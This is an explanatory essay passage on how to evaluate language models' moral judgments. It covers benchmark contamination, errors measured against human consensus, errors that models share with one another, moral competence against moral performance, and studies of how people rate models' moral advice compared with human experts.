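*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on published and unpublished cases. In the first experiment, six models and a group of ordinary people analysed 12 published stories by identifying the morally relevant features, weighting them, giving reasons, reaching a conclusion and listing any missing information. Another 590 people then compared pairs of these analyses without being told who had written them. No model did significantly worse than the human group on any of the five tasks, and several did better.

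The second experiment used 12 stories from an unpublished collection. Three of the models now did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features. According to the paper's statistical model, raters would have preferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to a person's on this task 53 percent of the time in the first experiment and 41 percent in the second.

This looks like the effect of contamination, but the researchers had also removed morally loaded language from the new stories and left the important facts among irrelevant details, which they emphasize as the explanation. They also used only the best human answer for each story. To separate the effects of familiarity and difficulty, they would need published and unpublished stories, each in a tidy and a cluttered version.

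They would also need far more than 12 stories to detect a moderate effect on verdicts. Even with 500 old and 500 new items, a model whose true rate of agreement with people is 88 percent on both sets will often score two points higher on one set than the other by chance. A difference of less than about four points would be weak evidence of contamination.

### Two models with the same score

Even if contamination is absent and scores have levelled off near the ceiling, the remaining errors might not be due to human disagreement, because equal scores can result from different errors.

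In a hypothetical test of 1,000 items, 98 percent of people give the same verdict on 700 items, and only 60 percent do on the other 300. Models are scored against the majority verdict of a very large panel. Two models each miss 120 items, so both match the majority 88 percent of the time. Model A's mistakes are all on the divided items, and Model B's are all on the nearly unanimous ones.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
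|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority, all items | 88% | 88% |
| Matches the majority, nearly unanimous items | 100% | 83% |
| Matches the majority, divided items | 60% | 100% |
| Matches one new person, all items | 84% | 75% |

The bottom row compares each model with newly recruited people. A typical person would match another person 83 percent of the time on this test, and the ceiling is 87 percent. Model A is therefore slightly better than a typical person, while Model B is much worse. Human disagreement could plausibly explain most of Model A's errors, but it explains almost none of Model B's.

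The simplest way to tell such models apart is to report errors separately for each consensus level. Real models seem to make both kinds of error. Russo and colleagues measured a gap that was small on dilemmas where people agreed and grew as people became more divided, as it would for Model A. But some of the leading models that Taubenfeld and colleagues tested also opposed people's preferred action where people agreed, and those errors resemble Model B's.

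Researchers can also ask new people to judge the items a model got wrong. On Model A's errors, 40 percent of the new people would agree with the model, compared with 2 percent on Model B's. New verdicts are especially useful when the original panel was small. If an item divides the population 60 to 40, the majority of a three-person panel will differ from the population's majority 35 percent of the time, so many of a model's apparent errors on such items will be due to who happened to be on the panel.

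Researchers who collect new verdicts only where the model and the panel disagreed will correct the chance results that counted against the model but keep those that counted in its favor. They should also ask new people about a sample of the items on which the model and the panel agreed.

### Errors that models share

Comparing models' errors with one another can also help, but shared errors alone don't prove a shared bias. If two models both give the population's majority verdict on every item, a panel of three people will mark both wrong on the same items, those where the panel's majority differs from the population's. Shared errors are stronger evidence of a shared bias when new annotators confirm that people agree on the item and the models still disagree with them.

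Some older models made opposite errors. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's study of forum posts, Llama 2 blamed the writer in 79.2 percent of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared the writer in 86.9 percent. Averaging several models' judgments reduces errors of this sort but can't remove an error that all of them make.

The best test of how much models share comes from outside morality. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compares five models with three people on 1,182 items. The task was to rate AI-written answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. One criterion, task quality, covered requirements a judge could verify. The researchers class the other two, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (made-up content), as subjective.

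The table shows the average correlations between two judges. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Criterion | Two people | Two models | A person and a model | Large panels of people and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.83 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.67 |

On linguistic acceptability, the models agreed with one another as much as people did, but they agreed with people much less. The last column estimates how closely the average of many such models would follow the average of many people:

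(person with model) / √(two people × two models)

For linguistic acceptability, this is 0.207 / √(0.357 × 0.356) = 0.58. If the models differed from people only as individual people differ from one another, the result would be about 1, because those differences disappear in large averages. A result well below 1 means the models have something in common that people don't share.

All three correlations compare one individual with another. When Mukherjee and colleagues instead compared each model with the average of three people, the correlation for task quality rose from 0.418 to 0.519. That is higher than the 0.474 between two people, but only because an average is easier to match than one person's judgment.

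Mukherjee and colleagues also averaged the ratings of two to five models. The averages came closer to people's ratings, but each extra model helped less, so they could estimate how close the average of an unlimited number of models would come. They report the results as angles, which the next table converts into correlations with the average rating of two people. The ceiling is calculated with the Spearman-Brown formula.

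| Criterion | One model | Unlimited panel of such models | One person | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

An unlimited panel would do better than a person on task quality and slightly worse on the other two criteria. On all three, it would level off far below the ceiling, so human disagreement doesn't explain the plateau. On the subjective criteria, the plateau is close to the human baseline, so someone could easily mistake it for human-level performance.

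The result has limits. Only one criterion was objective, so the contrast between the two types may not hold generally. The models' tendency to agree more with one another than with people also varied greatly between languages and almost vanished in Telugu. Adding similar models to a panel also differs from building a more capable model, which might not share their errors. The 500-item study by Machidon and colleagues would allow the same comparison for moral verdicts, since it has verdicts from three people and seven models on every item.

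### Whether the remaining difference is an error

Even if the model disagreed with people no more than people disagree with each other, it could still be at fault, depending on what its verdicts are for.

Some models are meant to match people's verdicts, for example when they stand in for participants in a psychology experiment. For these models, the last step of the argument works, because a forecaster can't be blamed for failing to predict what the available information doesn't determine. Judging a model by how well it matches people also makes any residual gap an error, even where the model's verdict seems wiser than people's. The great advantage of this standard is that researchers can apply it without first settling which moral views are correct.

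A majority verdict leaves out everyone who disagrees with it, which is a reason to have models predict the whole distribution of judgments. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) describes MedEthEx, an early system that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. It needed one definite answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. A model that learns only majority verdicts has a similar limitation. A model meant to show a hospital or a government how the public divides should report, for example, the 30 percent who dissent as well as the 70 percent who agree. Human disagreement doesn't excuse a gap in that case, because the model is supposed to predict the disagreement.

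Others treat people's verdicts as fallible evidence about what is right. Kilov and colleagues compare moral judgment to arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number larger, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. If morality is similar, some differences from people are improvements, and a model with no gap would repeat every common moral mistake. The analogy is weaker for checking answers. We can prove that multiplying by one half makes a positive number smaller, but there is no comparable proof that it is acceptable to refuse to babysit. A developer who relies on this view needs some independent reason to think that the model is right and most people are wrong, because otherwise they could mistake any of the model's errors for an improvement.

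An evaluator may also care more about how a model reached its verdict than about the verdict itself. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, distinguish *moral performance*, producing appropriate answers, from *moral competence*, producing them because of morally relevant considerations. A model could perform well by imitating what people have written about similar cases. The researchers argue that competence is a better guide to a model's future behaviour, which matters most in situations that no test has covered.

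Researchers can test for competence by changing details that should matter and details that shouldn't. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, gives an example based on the paper. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually acceptable if the lie is part of planning a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A competent model should change its verdict when the party is added but not when the day changes. It should do this on cases it hasn't seen before, in both open-ended and multiple-choice questions.

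Snoswell and colleagues prefer a related standard, *reasonableness*, which requires consistency, adequate reasons, verdicts within an acceptable range, and understandable mistakes. Two reasonable people can give opposite verdicts on the babysitting case, so a model that contradicts one of them hasn't necessarily made an error. Of the 69 papers Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, only 10 checked whether verdicts were reasonable, and none tested whether the reasons a model gave had produced its verdict.

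The reasonableness standard has a weakness, because somebody has to decide which verdicts are acceptable. If researchers base that decision on people's opinions, the measure again depends on human disagreement. If they use their own judgment, they need to defend it against people who would decide differently. Still, a wide range of acceptable verdicts is easier to defend than a single correct answer. It would exclude a verdict condemning an act that almost nobody could object to, but leave room for disagreement about babysitting.

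Zhu and Lazar provide some evidence on one part of competence, the ability to identify relevant considerations. They asked models to write criteria for judging an analysis of each dilemma, as the philosophers had done for MoReBench. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, the lists from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' criteria, while the same models' ordinary answers had met only 68 to 72 percent. Lists from four small models covered 81 to 86 percent, although their ordinary answers met only 54 to 58 percent. The models could evidently identify many considerations that they didn't mention when they answered the question.

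Zhu and Lazar also found 2.26 times as many criteria listed only by the models as listed only by the philosophers. The ratio is a weaker measure of moral insight than it seems, because many of the models' extra criteria concerned how to present an analysis, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The two sides were about equal on the most clearly moral criteria, which concerned consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of particular roles. The models had 1,448 of these that the philosophers lacked, and the philosophers had 1,330 that the models lacked. Listing considerations is also easier than weighing them, and people tend to reach different verdicts when they weigh them.

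### How people rate models' moral advice

Even if people can err in their own verdicts, they might recognize a better judgment when they read one. In several studies, people compared moral advice from models with advice from other people, and the models did well.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 286 US adults compared ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair, and the other was the best answer from a class of 68 students. Before they knew that a computer was involved, participants agreed more with GPT-4's passages and rated them as more intelligent, fair and trustworthy, though not more compassionate. The preference was moderate. On average, participants sided with GPT-4 in about two more of the ten pairs than they sided with the student.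 When the researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80 percent of participants identified that passage correctly more than half the time.

Part of the preference may be for GPT-4's writing. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to the study, makes this objection in its title. GPT-4's passages were also longer, averaging 405 characters compared with 324. In the example Aharoni and colleagues print, both passages condemn a robbery at gunpoint, so a preference between them can't be based on the verdict.

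The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues that compared GPT-4o with an expert, the Ethicist columnist Appiah. In the study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

Meincke and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of style by showing GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example. They also included MBA students and a panel of 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. When people saw both pieces of advice without knowing the source, they found GPT-4's more useful 57 percent of the time. The experts chose it 55.5 percent of the time, but the panel was too small to rule out an even split. People who rated one piece of advice at a time found the two sources about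 equally useful.

People also preferred the human expert's advice more often when they knew its source. In a second experiment with 642 people, participants who saw only the dilemmas said they would rather have a human expert's advice 72.6 percent of the time. Participants who read both pieces of advice preferred the human's 53.2 percent of the time when the sources were labelled and 46.3 percent when they were not.

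These results show that people find models' advice at least as good as a respected columnist's, but they are weak evidence that a model is right when it disagrees with most people. The raters judged whole replies, and a reply can be thoughtful and useful whatever its verdict. It is also unclear how well ordinary raters recognize moral expertise. In the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, raters scored professional philosophers' answers no higher than other people's. The philosophers may have reasoned no better about everyday cases, or the raters may have failed to recognize better reasoning. *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) notes that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise is possible.

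A better test would use cases on which the model opposes a clear majority. People who hold the majority view could read the best arguments for both verdicts, written in a similar style and without labels, and then judge the case again. If many of them adopted the model's verdict and still held it a few weeks later, it would be harder to dismiss the original difference as the model's error. This result wouldn't settle who was right, since people can be persuaded of something false.
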